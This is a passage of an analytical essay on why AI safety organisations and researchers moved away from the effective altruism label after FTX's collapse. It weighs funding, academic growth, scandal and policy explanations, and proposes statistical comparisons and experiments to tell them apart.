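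The Future Fund's split between EA and AI grants might not have lasted, though. Its own staff chose most of the EA grants by value, $24 million of the $34 million, and made only one AI grant, of $5 million. But the fund also gave more than 100 outside people budgets to recommend grants, and they favoured AI, recommending 60 AI grants worth $11 million and 41 EA grants worth $7 million. If the fund had expanded that scheme, AI safety might have gained more than EA. Some of the EA money would also have trained people who then went to work on AI. If FTX had survived, most likely both would have grown quickly and more AI safety recruits would have come through programmes with "EA" in their names.

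### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

The effects of the funding shock should have been fading by March 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AI. The charity thought companies could plausibly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It planned to do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI and to put less effort into EA community building. It kept its old articles online and said that EA values were still important to its decisions.

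80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so FTX cannot have given it the idea that AI was important. The timing does not suggest a reaction to the scandal either, since the announcement came 28 months later. The announcement also reaffirmed the charity's EA values, which it would have had little reason to do if it were desperate to distance itself from its past.

One reader was sad to lose a trusted source of advice on many causes and wanted the AI work put into a sister organisation with its own name. A member of the 80,000 Hours team replied that a separate site was still possible, but that the existing one didn't convey how urgent they thought AI had become, and they wanted to be honest with readers about that. Five of the eight people in the 2023 survey had wanted similar openness, so the new strategy partly settled an old argument.

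The critic who described a "tidal wave" of effective altruists becoming AI safety people suspected mixed motives. Organisations might be responding, laudably, to faster progress in AI, but might also, "perhaps less laudably", be "wanting to cut ties with the past after FTX". The critic mainly complained that 80,000 Hours now treated the question of how to do the most good as settled. Arden Koehler, who works there, replied that people and organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate outcome to do good.

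The same critic gave a fictionalised account of a retreat held by a former EA group that had taken a neutral name. Three or four of the 25 participants were vegetarian or vegan, whereas the critic would once have expected about 70%. Nearly all the sessions were about AI. Because the account is partly invented, it is poor evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates how dropping the EA name might attract different people, who have no EA identity to give up.

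80,000 Hours separated recruitment from EA only in its messaging. Someone who finds an AI job through its website today may hear much less about EA than a reader did in 2019. But Coefficient Giving is still its largest funder and had given it over $20 million by 2025, according to the encyclopaedia entry *80,000 Hours*, which also lists Bankman-Fried among its past donors.

### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

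Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) attributes the foundation's name change mainly to its work with new donors. For most of its history it had worked almost entirely for Moskovitz and Tuna, and outsiders assumed it still did. The "Open" in its old name had also referred to unusual transparency, including publishing notes of most conversations with experts, which the foundation had found hard to keep up as it grew. Coefficient Giving told EA Forum readers that the old name had also caused confusion, with some journalists thinking it was part of OpenAI and some applicants thinking it was the Open Society Foundations.

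These reasons are believable. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by mid-November. Its leadership had been discussing the name since at least February 2025 and was prepared to keep the existing one if nobody found a better one. When asked whether its relationship with EA would change, the foundation answered "Nope" and promised to keep funding organisations such as CEA.

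Berger was more candid about EA's image ten months later, when Ben Smith interviewed him for Semafor in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He said that the EA label "definitely has a lot of baggage" and had taken "a lot of reputational hits", though he still agreed with EA's goal and said many of his staff came from outside EA. He didn't say which hits he meant or that they had influenced the new name. A foundation courting wealthy donors has good reason to consider such hits, so reputation may well have made the change more attractive. But neither the old name nor the new one mentions EA, so the change did nothing to hide the connection.

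The foundation also turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can support separately, a less noticed change that could matter more. It used to pay for AI field-building and longtermist EA groups from a single programme, but has now split that programme's work between a fund for AI and a fund that covers other global catastrophic risks and EA. The same team still does the same work, but a donor who cares about AI and dislikes EA can now give to the AI fund alone. If many donors do this, money for AI safety will begin to separate from money for EA, even though both pass through the same foundation.

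### Who paid for the separation

Moskovitz and Tuna's money supported CEA, 80,000 Hours and the Harvard and MIT AI safety groups. An obvious objection to the funding explanation is therefore that money was only the means of separation, and the real cause was whatever led Open Philanthropy to fund AI safety groups instead of more EA groups. If FTX led it to move $1 million from EA groups to AI safety groups, then FTX caused whatever the $1 million achieved. The same would be true of rapid progress in AI if that were the reason for the move. Counting the grant as a further cause would be double counting.

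The objection is largely right about Open Philanthropy's decisions after 2022, but less so about how the groups began. Students started Harvard's group in the spring of 2022, a year before the earliest grant that Good Ventures mentions, and 230 students applied to its reading course that autumn. Somebody was already paying for the office, so the group had some money, but funding alone doesn't explain why so many students applied. Their interest in the subject was a cause in its own right, and it overlaps with the academic explanation.

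People can also have a good reason to do something but lack the money to do it. Many people in EA could see the case for recruiting students directly into AI safety, but students needed reading lists, mentors and meeting rooms before they could enter the field that way. Without a funder willing to pay for these, the same students might have joined an EA group because it was the only group on campus that discussed AI risk.

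To measure how much difference the money makes, Kairos could track Pathfinder applicants who narrowly won a place and those who narrowly missed one, since they should otherwise be similar. If most of those who missed out started AI safety groups anyway, funding only helped students do what they would have done without it. If they joined EA groups or gave up, funding was necessary to the separation, regardless of who provided it or why.

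New donors will make the influence of EA-linked money easier to judge. If Anthropic and OpenAI go public, Smith expects a wave of donations, mainly to Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, and cites an estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets. The OpenAI Foundation already shares some of Coefficient Giving's interests in AI. If the groups it funds choose the same names and recruit in the same places as Coefficient Giving's, the donor's ties to EA probably never mattered much to how AI safety groups presented themselves.

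## Testing the academic explanation

According to the academic explanation, once companies had deployed language models, much of AI safety grew through work on practical problems that doesn't require a view about human extinction. For example, a bank that deploys a chatbot wants it to quote the right interest rate, keep other customers' details private and refuse to help a fraudster. To work on any of these problems, a doctoral student needs only a model to test, a benchmark to score it on and a conference that might accept the results. In this account, the newcomers came through supervisors, conferences and company jobs, so they had no EA label to drop, and EA's share of the field fell as they arrived.

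Most academics saw alignment research as "very fringe" until quite recently, David Krueger of the University of Montreal says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra of Harvard compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

### Counting the papers

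How fast safety research has grown depends on what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a narrow definition, counting a paper only if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Fairness and privacy counted as ethics, and the robustness of simpler systems, such as image classifiers, went into a separate class. Language models sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences this way, which gave 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. By a similar definition, 8.3% of the papers accepted in 2026 by ICLR and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, were safety papers.

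Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", which includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a still broader definition, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), which reports ETO's earlier figures, and ETO's *The state of global AI research* allow a comparison between the growth of safety-related research and that of AI research in general.

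| Count | What it includes | Growth in these papers | Growth in the wider field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | Alignment, interpretability and security of highly capable systems | 38-fold, 2020–2025 | Nearly threefold at the same conferences |
| Stanford HAI | Safety, security, fairness, privacy and transparency | 4.6-fold, 2019–2025 | About the same at general conferences, where the share stayed near 8% |
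| DailyAI, from ETO | Anything commonly linked to safety | About fourfold, 2017–2022 | More than twofold |

A 38-fold rise and a flat share can both be right if many researchers changed what they studied. Silva counts attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on chatbots as safety research. A robustness researcher who switched from image classifiers to chatbots in 2023 therefore began to count as a safety researcher without changing aims or forming any connection with EA.

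The topics also fit the academic explanation. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of Silva's safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 are about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents that MIRI pioneered, had about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, but its share of safety papers fell from 18% to 0.6% because other topics grew.

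The biggest jump came between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release. The scandal explanation explains little of this growth, because FTX's collapse gave nobody a reason to write a paper on red-teaming. The mainstreaming explanation is a more serious rival to the academic one, because ChatGPT both alarmed the public and gave researchers something to study. But if alarm about extinction had been the main motive, there would probably be more than 28 papers on the topics closest to it. Workshops might help to date the change, but nobody appears to have published a count of them. ICML's workshop on mechanistic interpretability presumably began in 2024, since AI Safety Tracker lists the 2026 workshop as the third annual one.

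Much of the growth also happened far from EA's centres in California and England. ETO's *AI safety* reports that between 2019 and 2024 the number of articles rose by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. Because ETO defines AI safety so broadly, many of these articles will have little to do with the risks that concern effective altruists.

Some effective altruists have tried to count papers by motive instead of topic. A compiler of the *TAI safety bibliographic database* described Dan Hendrycks's papers as "very borderline" because they would probably exist even if nobody were trying to make transformative AI safe. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, so this test can exclude even prominent people in the field. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* collected nearly 4,000 papers and concluded that most of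 their authors were "playing the university/academic game", writing novel papers to gain citations and jobs. This was a complaint about quality, but it also fits the academic explanation, which relies on ordinary career incentives.

### What researchers think of safety and EA

Machine learning researchers were becoming more supportive of AI safety before FTX failed. In a 2016 survey, 47% thought the field should give it higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found significantly more support in a later survey, though the difference may partly reflect how each survey defined safety. Only 3% of the later respondents had never heard of AI safety, and 15% were very familiar with it. In 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed more than 2,700 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the survey's leader,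 says they "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, but this is surely an overstatement for such a large group.

Researchers can support AI safety without sharing EA's reasons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 66% were academics and 9% worked in AI safety. Most were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources. Safety researchers broadly accept this idea, and it is central to the older arguments for AI risk. When another survey asked AI researchers to name their single biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk.

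No survey appears to have asked a large sample of machine learning researchers about EA itself, so the best evidence is indirect. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some of the forum's confident claims led established academics to think its users were at "the peak of 'mount stupid'", meaning very confident and very ignorant. Academics who thought this of rationalists would have been unlikely to call themselves effective altruists, whether or not FTX had collapsed.

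*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, 71% of them in academia, recruited mainly through a conference. Respondents averaged 4.4 years of experience, so the average start date was around late 2021, before FTX collapsed and ChatGPT was released. But the team mostly contacted people who had already published or held senior positions, so it will have missed many newcomers. The survey was about research methods, but a similar one could also ask about EA.

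Social scientists have studied the part of AI safety that is closest to EA. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and described a close-knit community that had its own jargon and relied heavily on trust and reputation. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared AI safety with tropical diseases and cultured meat as areas of EA philanthropy. Both teams began with places or causes where effective altruists were active, so neither could estimate what share of safety researchers belong to EA. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* thought its organisers had made a similar choice, and guessed that the people they invited represented about 30% of thinking in the field.

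### Professors, governments and public money

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were well known for their work on neural networks long before EA existed, and both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists them among the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement. A student whose supervisor thought the subject was fringe could now point to two of the most respected people in machine learning. Hinton has mostly helped by speaking publicly, while Bengio has also led the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks for governments, and in 2025 launched LawZero, a safety research organisation.

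Academic standing doesn't always mean independence from EA's donors. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made his reputation outside EA, but when he founded a centre for safe AI at Berkeley in 2016, the EA funder Open Philanthropy immediately gave it $5.6 million, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*.

Governments also offered jobs and money. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, so a researcher could work on dangerous capabilities as a civil servant. Some of the staff still came from EA circles. Transformer describes Paul Christiano, the former Open Philanthropy adviser, as head of safety at the American institute. In 2025 Britain's institute replaced "safety" in its name with "security", and America's replaced it with "standards and innovation".

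*A genealogy of AI safety* lists grants of $159 million from Britain's institute, $74 million from ARIA (a British research funding agency), $36.5 million from Canada, and about $20 million each from the US National Science Foundation and Australia. These make up about 40% of the $764 million in grants the paper itemises, and it concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

That conclusion is doubtful. The author itemised $335 million from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, most of it apparently from governments and other new funders. But Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, so the list probably omits a lot of philanthropy. A safer conclusion is that public money has become substantial and that a university researcher can now seek a safety grant without approaching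 an EA-linked donor.

### Tracing grants and co-authors

Investigators could estimate how many safety researchers lack EA ties by looking up everyone who published a safety paper at a fixed set of conferences. Before starting, they would list the funders, fellowships, employers and student groups that count as EA-linked. They would then mark a researcher as linked in a given year if the researcher had acknowledged a listed funder in any paper up to that year, or had a listed job, fellowship or student group on their CV. They would report the percentage of unlinked researchers each year, with a separate figure for people publishing on safety for the first time.

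Co-authorship could show whether unlinked authors entered the field independently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, built a network of researchers who had written papers together and found that 83% of collaborations joined people in the same category, such as safety or ethics. They also shuffled the categories among authors at random to check that chance could not explain the result. Someone could reuse the method with "EA-linked" and "unlinked" as the categories. If most unlinked newcomers had first published with a linked researcher, that would suggest they entered through EA rather than independently.

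Acknowledgements are an imperfect guide to a paper's ties to EA. Authors rarely mention in them that they once ran an EA student group, and one student's Open Philanthropy grant can make a paper with 12 authors look EA-funded.

A rough version of the test exists for papers rather than authors, covering ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had affiliations or acknowledgements linking them to a safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available texts had such a link, or 16%. The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for that would still leave more than 80% of the 2026 papers with no visible link. The share linked specifically to EA may have been smaller, because the list of organisations also included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Bengio's institute in Montreal.

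### The early money and the later crowd

One objection to the academic explanation is that EA-linked donors paid for much of the academic work that made safety respectable. They certainly paid for some of it. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that Open Philanthropy spent $1.2 million on technical safety in 2015 and $81.7 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy also gave a grant to Russell's centre when few other funders were interested. The reply is that later entrants far outnumber the people those donors supported.

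The conference paper data support the reply. Across all years, only about 5% of safety papers at the three conferences (about 120 of some 2,300) credit Open Philanthropy, though that is far more than credit any other philanthropic funder. The number of papers with no visible connection to any safety organisation or funder rose from four in 2019 to about 800 in 2026. Even if a third of those 800 had hidden EA ties, the unconnected papers from 2026 would still outnumber the rest.

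The evidence for the academic explanation is weaker when counting people. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had published only on safety, broadly defined to include robustness, but just 13% of them had more than one paper in the collection. Many newcomers may write one paper on jailbreaking chatbots and then move to another subject, which would reduce EA's share of authors without adding lasting members to the field.

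Conferences also leave out much of the work that EA-linked donors fund. Transformer describes non-profit researchers who publish on LessWrong or as preprints because peer review is too slow, and says effective altruists dominate this side of the field. The reply therefore holds for machine learning departments, but nobody has shown it holds for independent non-profits.

EA-linked money may also have drawn in some of the academics. Saphra and a co-author joked in 2024 about why language researchers had taken up mechanistic interpretability: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If grants persuaded professors to change research topics, the academic and funding explanations overlap, even for professors who never thought about EA.

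Ideas can spread in the same way. In 2017 Christiano and the researcher Jan Leike helped develop a method in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. As this training became standard practice in machine learning, the number of preprints on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. Many people who now use the method may never have heard of Christiano or Open Philanthropy. Their work owes something to EA's early interest in AI, but they never had an EA label to give up.

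## Comparisons that could tell the causes apart

The share of AI safety groups using the EA label falls when a charity deletes the name from its home page, but also when a professor who hasn't heard of EA founds a safety lab. A fall in that share therefore fits all five explanations. The explanations differ in what they predict about EA's other causes, whose opinions matter, and whether the change comes from existing groups or new ones.

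| Explanation | Which causes lose the label | Whose opinion matters | Existing or new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal | All of EA's causes, including global health and animal welfare | Anyone who connects EA with FTX, including a group's own staff | Existing groups drop it, mostly soon after November 2022, and effective altruists who found new groups avoid it |
| Mainstreaming | AI safety | The public, including possible recruits | Mostly new groups |
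| Policy | Every cause that lobbies governments, but AI safety most | Officials, politicians and political reporters | Existing groups as they take up government work, and new policy groups |
| Funding and student groups | AI safety, and any other cause with its own recruiting budget | Students and funders | New groups |
| Academic | AI safety | Machine learning researchers | New groups whose founders never used the label |

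No single column can tell the causes apart. For example, the scandal and policy explanations both predict that existing groups will drop the label. Some animal welfare groups also lobby governments, so the policy explanation could apply to them too. The most useful comparison is with groups that shared the damage to EA's reputation but had little to do with AI or politics, such as charities that hand out bednets.

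### Label use in EA's other causes

The standard method for such comparisons is difference-in-differences. A researcher measures the change in a group exposed to the supposed cause, then subtracts the change in a similar group that was not exposed. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out.

Global health charities were exposed to the FTX scandal but not to most of what was peculiar to AI, such as ChatGPT and the new interest of machine learning researchers. Subtracting the change among global health charities from the change in AI safety therefore estimates the effect of the AI-specific factors. If the scandal hurt every cause area equally, its effect cancels out.

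Nobody has published such a comparison, but there are some individual cases. The clearest example of a group outside AI dropping the label is the EA Consulting Network, which was founded in 2019 to introduce management consultants to EA and became Consultants for Impact in 2024. It said the new name gave it more independence, looked more professional and better reflected the variety of philosophies it drew on, including EA. A reader replied that this seemed to imply "now EA is a toxic brand". The group answered that it had changed from a community project into a service that matches consultants with jobs, and wanted a broader entry point.

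That answer is plausible, but a professional-looking name would have been useful in 2019 as well. The claim about philosophies is easier to check. When another reader asked whether the group would run programmes based on ideas outside EA, the group said it was exploring the Japanese concept of ikigai and the psychology of "flow". If its programmes still draw only on EA a few years later, the claim about philosophies will look weaker.

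GiveWell is a less useful comparison than its size suggests. In a 2013 blog post, *Effective altruism*, GiveWell said it was "proud to be part of the nascent 'effective altruist' movement". Twelve years later its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, recalled that post on the Rational Reminder podcast (*Episode 372*), but said that GiveWell had never fully adopted the movement as its identity. He thought this had "helped insulate us" from Bankman-Fried's disgrace. A group that hardly used the EA label in 2021 had little use of it to drop in 2023, so a comparison group full of charities like GiveWell would look stable whatever FTX did to EA's reputation.

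Several groups outside AI kept the label. The podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp introduced Karolina Sarek as a guest from the EA Animal Welfare Fund in its round-up of 2025. The fund belongs to EA Funds, which kept its name after a scandal even though Jonas Vollmer had wanted to change it in 2021. Giving What We Can has worked with Effective Altruism Australia, which lets Australians make tax-deductible donations. The head of Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme shared his story on EA's main website, in *Lewis Bollard*, but the profile is undated and could predate the scandals.

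Other cases would mislead a researcher who looked only at names. Christians for Impact has no EA in its name but builds its community through a project called Effective Altruism for Christians. In October 2024 it published *Living Out Our Faith*, an introduction to EA that recommends EA as a way to combine compassion with careful thinking. Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts charities in global health and animal welfare, changed its name in February 2024, but neither the old name nor the new one mentioned EA. Joey and Sarek (2024) explained in *Ambitious Impact (AIM)* that the organisation now ran programmes for people who didn't want to found a charity. Giving What We Can left its legal parent, Effective Ventures, to become an independent charity, but said its mission was unchanged.

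These cases don't fit a version of the scandal explanation in which every group that could drop the EA label did. But they aren't a random sample, and groups that still have EA in their names are easier to find than groups that removed it. The EA Animal Welfare Fund also presumably raises much of its money from effective altruists, whom the label helps attract. An AI policy group that wants to meet senators can't expect the same benefit. A fair comparison would match groups by audience as well as by cause, comparing student groups with student groups and donation funds with donation funds.

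### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Between October 2022 and October 2026, use of the EA label falls from 60% to 20% among AI safety groups and from 50% to 35% among groups working on EA's other causes.

(60 − 20) − (50 − 35) = 40 − 15 = 25

So 15 points of the fall are shared and 25 are specific to AI. It would be a mistake to treat the 15 points as the effect of the scandals, or the 25 points as the effect of everything else.

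Some of the 15 points might have been lost without any scandal. For instance, Vollmer's complaint in 2021 that the name sounds smug applied to every cause. Groups outside AI also had their own problems. In *Responses to Board comments* (2023), GiveWell expected Open Philanthropy's support to keep falling from the $350 million it gave in 2022, and hoped to raise $500 million a year from other donors by 2025. A charity that starts to need donors who have never heard of EA has a reason to stop mentioning it.

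The growth of AI safety may have affected the other causes too. Claire Zabel's memo described people in global health and animal welfare who thought that work on existential risk was harming their reputations. If a bednet charity drops the EA label because the public now associates it with AI doom, then the growth of AI safety caused part of the supposedly shared fall in use of the label.

The 25 points may include some of the scandals' effect, because FTX was closer to AI safety than to global health. The FTX Future Fund classed $20 million of its grants as AI, and Bankman-Fried led an investment round in Anthropic. GiveWell received $1.5 million from the FTX Foundation in February 2022, according to GiveWell's *Assorted updates*, and had passed all of it on to its top charities by June. If FTX embarrassed AI safety groups more than it embarrassed health charities, the subtraction removes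 only the embarrassment they shared and counts the rest as specific to AI.

The problem is easier to see with symbols. Let *g* be a trend common to all causes, *a* the effect of AI-specific causes, *k* the effect of the other causes' own troubles, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the effects of the scandals on AI safety groups and on other groups. Then

40 = *g* + *s*₁ + *a*

15 = *g* + *s*₂ + *k*

and subtracting gives 25 = *a* + (*s*₁ − *s*₂) − *k*. The 25 points equal *a* only if the scandals hit both groups equally hard and the other causes had no troubles of their own. There are two equations and five unknowns, so very different histories fit the same data. Here are two of them, with *k* set at zero for simplicity.

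| Points lost to | If the scandals mattered little | If the scandals mattered a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Common trend (*g*) | 10 | 0 |
| Scandals, other causes (*s*₂) | 5 | 15 |
| Scandals, AI safety (*s*₁) | 5 | 30 |
| AI-specific causes (*a*) | 25 | 10 |

The scandals could therefore account for anything from an eighth to three-quarters of the fall among AI safety groups, and more extreme values are possible. Archived websites from 2018 to 2022 would narrow the range by showing how fast each group of causes was giving up the label before FTX failed. If neither was giving it up, *g* is probably small.

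The result also depends on whether the declines are measured in percentage points or as a proportion of each group's starting level. The other causes lost 30% of their label users. If shared forces had removed the same proportion of AI safety's label users, its share would have fallen from 60% to 42%, leaving 22 points specific to AI instead of 25. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if one group had started with much higher use of the label than the other.

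Small samples are a bigger worry. If a researcher drew a fresh sample of 40 groups from each side at each date, the margin of error on the 25 points would be about 29 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. Following the same 80 groups would reduce the margin to about 19 points, provided no group adopted the label in the meantime.

The years after 2023 also help separate the causes, because memories of a scandal fade while AI becomes steadily more prominent. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*, a report on its work in 2025, says there are signs that the EA brand has stabilised, though not because of CEA's efforts to improve it. If the scandals did most of the damage, health and animal groups should have stopped dropping the label by about 2025, and some new ones might have adopted it. But few groups that have paid for a new name and website will change back, so a lack of returns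 would be only weak evidence against this explanation.

### Following FTX's money

If FTX caused the separation partly through its money, groups that depended on that money should have changed more than groups that never had any. A researcher could divide each group's FTX grants by its annual budget and see whether groups with higher ratios reduced their use of the effective altruism label more. GiveWell's $1.5 million from FTX was about 0.25% of the roughly $580 million it raised in 2022, while a small AI safety institute might have got half its budget from FTX.

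FTX's foundation did not hand out grants at random. The New York Times, as quoted in *NY Times on the FTX implosion's impact on EA*, reported that a significant share went to groups building the EA movement. The two largest listed grants from the Future Fund were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA can hardly stop using the words "effective altruism", so the largest recipients would include some of the groups least able to drop the label. The researcher might then find no link between FTX money and rebranding even if the money mattered a great deal to the other groups.

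Restricting the comparison to AI safety groups would reduce this bias. An even better comparison would be between groups that had spent an FTX grant and groups that had been promised one but had not received it by 11 November 2022. Both lost expected income, but only those that had spent a grant had taken money that might belong to defrauded customers. If they dropped the effective altruism label more often, then having taken that money mattered as well as losing income.

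Even a perfect comparison of groups that FTX funded with groups it didn't would miss the damage FTX did to the groups it never funded. An official who thinks badly of EA because of Bankman-Fried won't check whether a particular institute took his money. If the scandal hurt everyone who used the EA label equally, both kinds of group would have dropped the label at the same rate, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the scandal had no effect.

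### Comparing countries

News of FTX and ChatGPT reached every country where EA is active, so comparing countries is a poor way to separate the effects of the scandals from those of mainstreaming. It is a better test of the policy explanation, because the political attacks of September 2026 came from American officials. If those attacks made the label harmful to use, AI policy groups in Washington should have dropped it that autumn more often than similar groups in London or Brussels. Public opinion is also fairly easy to compare. *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?*, a betting market on a Rethink Priorities pilot study, describes a British sample weighted to match the population by age, region, education and 2024 vote. Researchers could put the same questions to Americans and Germans.

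Comparing countries is difficult because AI safety groups have close ties across borders. A London institute may depend on a foundation in San Francisco, hire from American universities and read the same online forums as groups in Berkeley. If it drops the EA label because its American donors are nervous, the comparison will understate the effect of American politics. Most capitals also have few AI policy groups, and Britain and the United States differ in more than their politicians' opinion of EA. The British government, for instance, employs many safety researchers directly. A researcher could allow for some of these differences by comparing AI groups with global health groups within each country, then comparing the results between countries, but that would divide an already small sample further.

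### Experiments on officials and researchers

Archived websites can show when a group dropped the EA label, but not whether the label was hurting it. An experiment can measure that by asking congressional staff or machine learning researchers to rate a fictional expert described with or without an EA past. Some of them would first read a news story about FTX.

Rethink Priorities already runs experiments on how the public reacts to EA's names and messages. The project's proposal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, was titled *Experiments to test EA / longtermist framings and branding*. It included plans to examine differences by age, sex, race and student status. It did not mention policy staff or FTX, although one of its stated aims was to inform decisions as large as whether to stop promoting "effective altruism". David Moss, who manages the research, explained on Manifund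 that such work had been neglected because broad studies are slightly useful to many organisations but not useful enough to any one of them to pay for. Open Philanthropy eventually covered the rest of the cost.

Recruiting enough of the right people would be hard. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a researcher needs about 280 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point penalty for an EA past. Detecting whether the FTX story makes that penalty half a point larger takes about 1,130, because the estimate depends on four averages instead of two, each with its own error. An online panel can supply that many members of the public within days, but there may not be that many congressional staff who work on AI.

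The result would also be ambiguous if the FTX story made no difference to the ratings. Readers might not care about FTX, or the words "effective altruism" might already have made them think of it. To tell these apart, the researcher could ask a separate group what comes to mind when they hear "effective altruism". A third version of the news story, about effective altruists lobbying for AI laws, would help separate the effect of the scandal from that of politics. If it lowered the ratings as much as the fraud story did, the scandal would be no more damaging than the lobbying.

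Experiments also measure opinion only at the time they are run. An official's reaction in 2027 will reflect the political attacks of 2026, and nobody can now find out how the same official would have reacted in January 2023. Older evidence may exist, though. When Moss's team wrote its proposal, it had completed over 40 substantial projects, including tests of organisation names, and more than 80% of its projects were private commissions. Rethink Priorities could publish how many name tests were ordered each quarter without revealing the clients or results. A jump in December 2022 would suggest that FTX had made organisations worry about their names.

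### Minutes, briefs and memories

The most direct way to learn why a group dropped the label is to read what its leaders wrote when they decided. GiveWell publishes many of its board papers, and one of them shows what such records can reveal. In GiveWell (2022), a paper for the March 2022 board meeting, staff asked for advice on the "opportunities and risks" of growing interest in EA. They mentioned the success of FTX and noted that Bankman-Fried wanted to fund "alternative versions" of GiveWell. They also worried about organisations that paid lip service to EA without engaging deeply with it. Interviews conducted after Bankman-Fried was imprisoned could not have reliably established that, eight months before FTX collapsed, GiveWell already saw EA's prominence as both an opportunity and a risk, and saw him as a possible backer of competitors.

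The same archive leaves out a lot, even though GiveWell is an open organisation. GiveWell (2023) lists seven attachments for the February 2023 board meeting, six of them marked as redacted. That was the first year in which the board could look back on FTX. In August the chair complained that the board had discussed things in February that "are not captured in the minutes". He also asked for news of the FTX grant, but GiveWell notes that it removed the details from the published answer. GiveWell (2024) does list an update on the organisation's settlement with the FTX estate. Most AI safety groups are younger and smaller than GiveWell and publish no board papers, so a researcher would have to ask for them privately.

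People may be more candid in other documents than in minutes. When Consultants for Impact announced its new name, it thanked a long list of people for help with the brand. The instructions it gave them and the names it considered would be better evidence of its motives than the announcement. Escaping the EA label was probably not the purpose if the alternatives included "EA Careers for Consultants", but a list of names that all avoided EA would suggest that it was.

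Interviews can fill gaps, but people tend to remember the past in whatever way is now convenient. For example, someone who heard only Hassenfeld's account on the podcast would probably underestimate how warmly GiveWell had spoken of EA in its 2013 blog post, 12 years earlier. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because a group can be proud to belong to a movement without making the movement its identity. An interviewer should ask people to find an email or draft from the time, and question several people from the same group separately. It would also help to interview groups that considered dropping the label and kept it. If they worried about FTX just as much as the groups that dropped the label, that worry alone was not enough to make a group drop it.

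### Causes that reinforce each other

People in these debates often want to know what percentage of the separation was due to FTX. One commenter on *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* wondered how much of people's reluctance to use the label was "brand protection" and how much was a feeling that EA's leaders had betrayed them, and suspected it was both. Such questions have no single answer if the causes strengthen each other.

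In an invented example, the scandals alone would have reduced use of the label by 5 points and the growth of policy work alone by 10. Together they reduced it by 40, because a bad reputation does the most harm when a group needs the trust of politicians. Without the scandals the fall would have been 10 points, so they made a difference of 30, or 75% of the total. Without the policy work the fall would have been 5 points, so it made a difference of 35, or 88%. The percentages add up to about 163%, but both are correct, because each measures how much smaller the fall would have been without that cause.

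The sum can also be far too low. If either the scandals or the policy work alone would have made a board change its organisation's name, removing just one of them would not have prevented the change, so each would get 0% of the credit.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes the causes' shares add up to 100%. It averages the difference each cause makes over every order in which the causes could have arrived. In the example, the scandals add 5 points if they come first and 30 if they come second, an average of 17.5, or 44% of the fall. Policy work gets the other 56%. This is a fair way to divide responsibility, but the shares don't describe any real or hypothetical history. The 10-point fall from policy work alone, not the 44%, is the relevant figure for judging whether AI safety would have left EA without FTX.

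A single decision can also have several reasons. *Distinguishing between the philosophy of EA and the EA* advises effective altruists not to use the term when trying to influence policy, because the movement has had a lot of bad press, can seem elitist and may look political to officials. Someone who followed this advice would be responding both to scandal and to the needs of policy work, and might be unable to say whether either reason alone would have been enough. An interviewer could still ask whether they would have used the label in a particular meeting if FTX had never collapsed, which is easier to answer.

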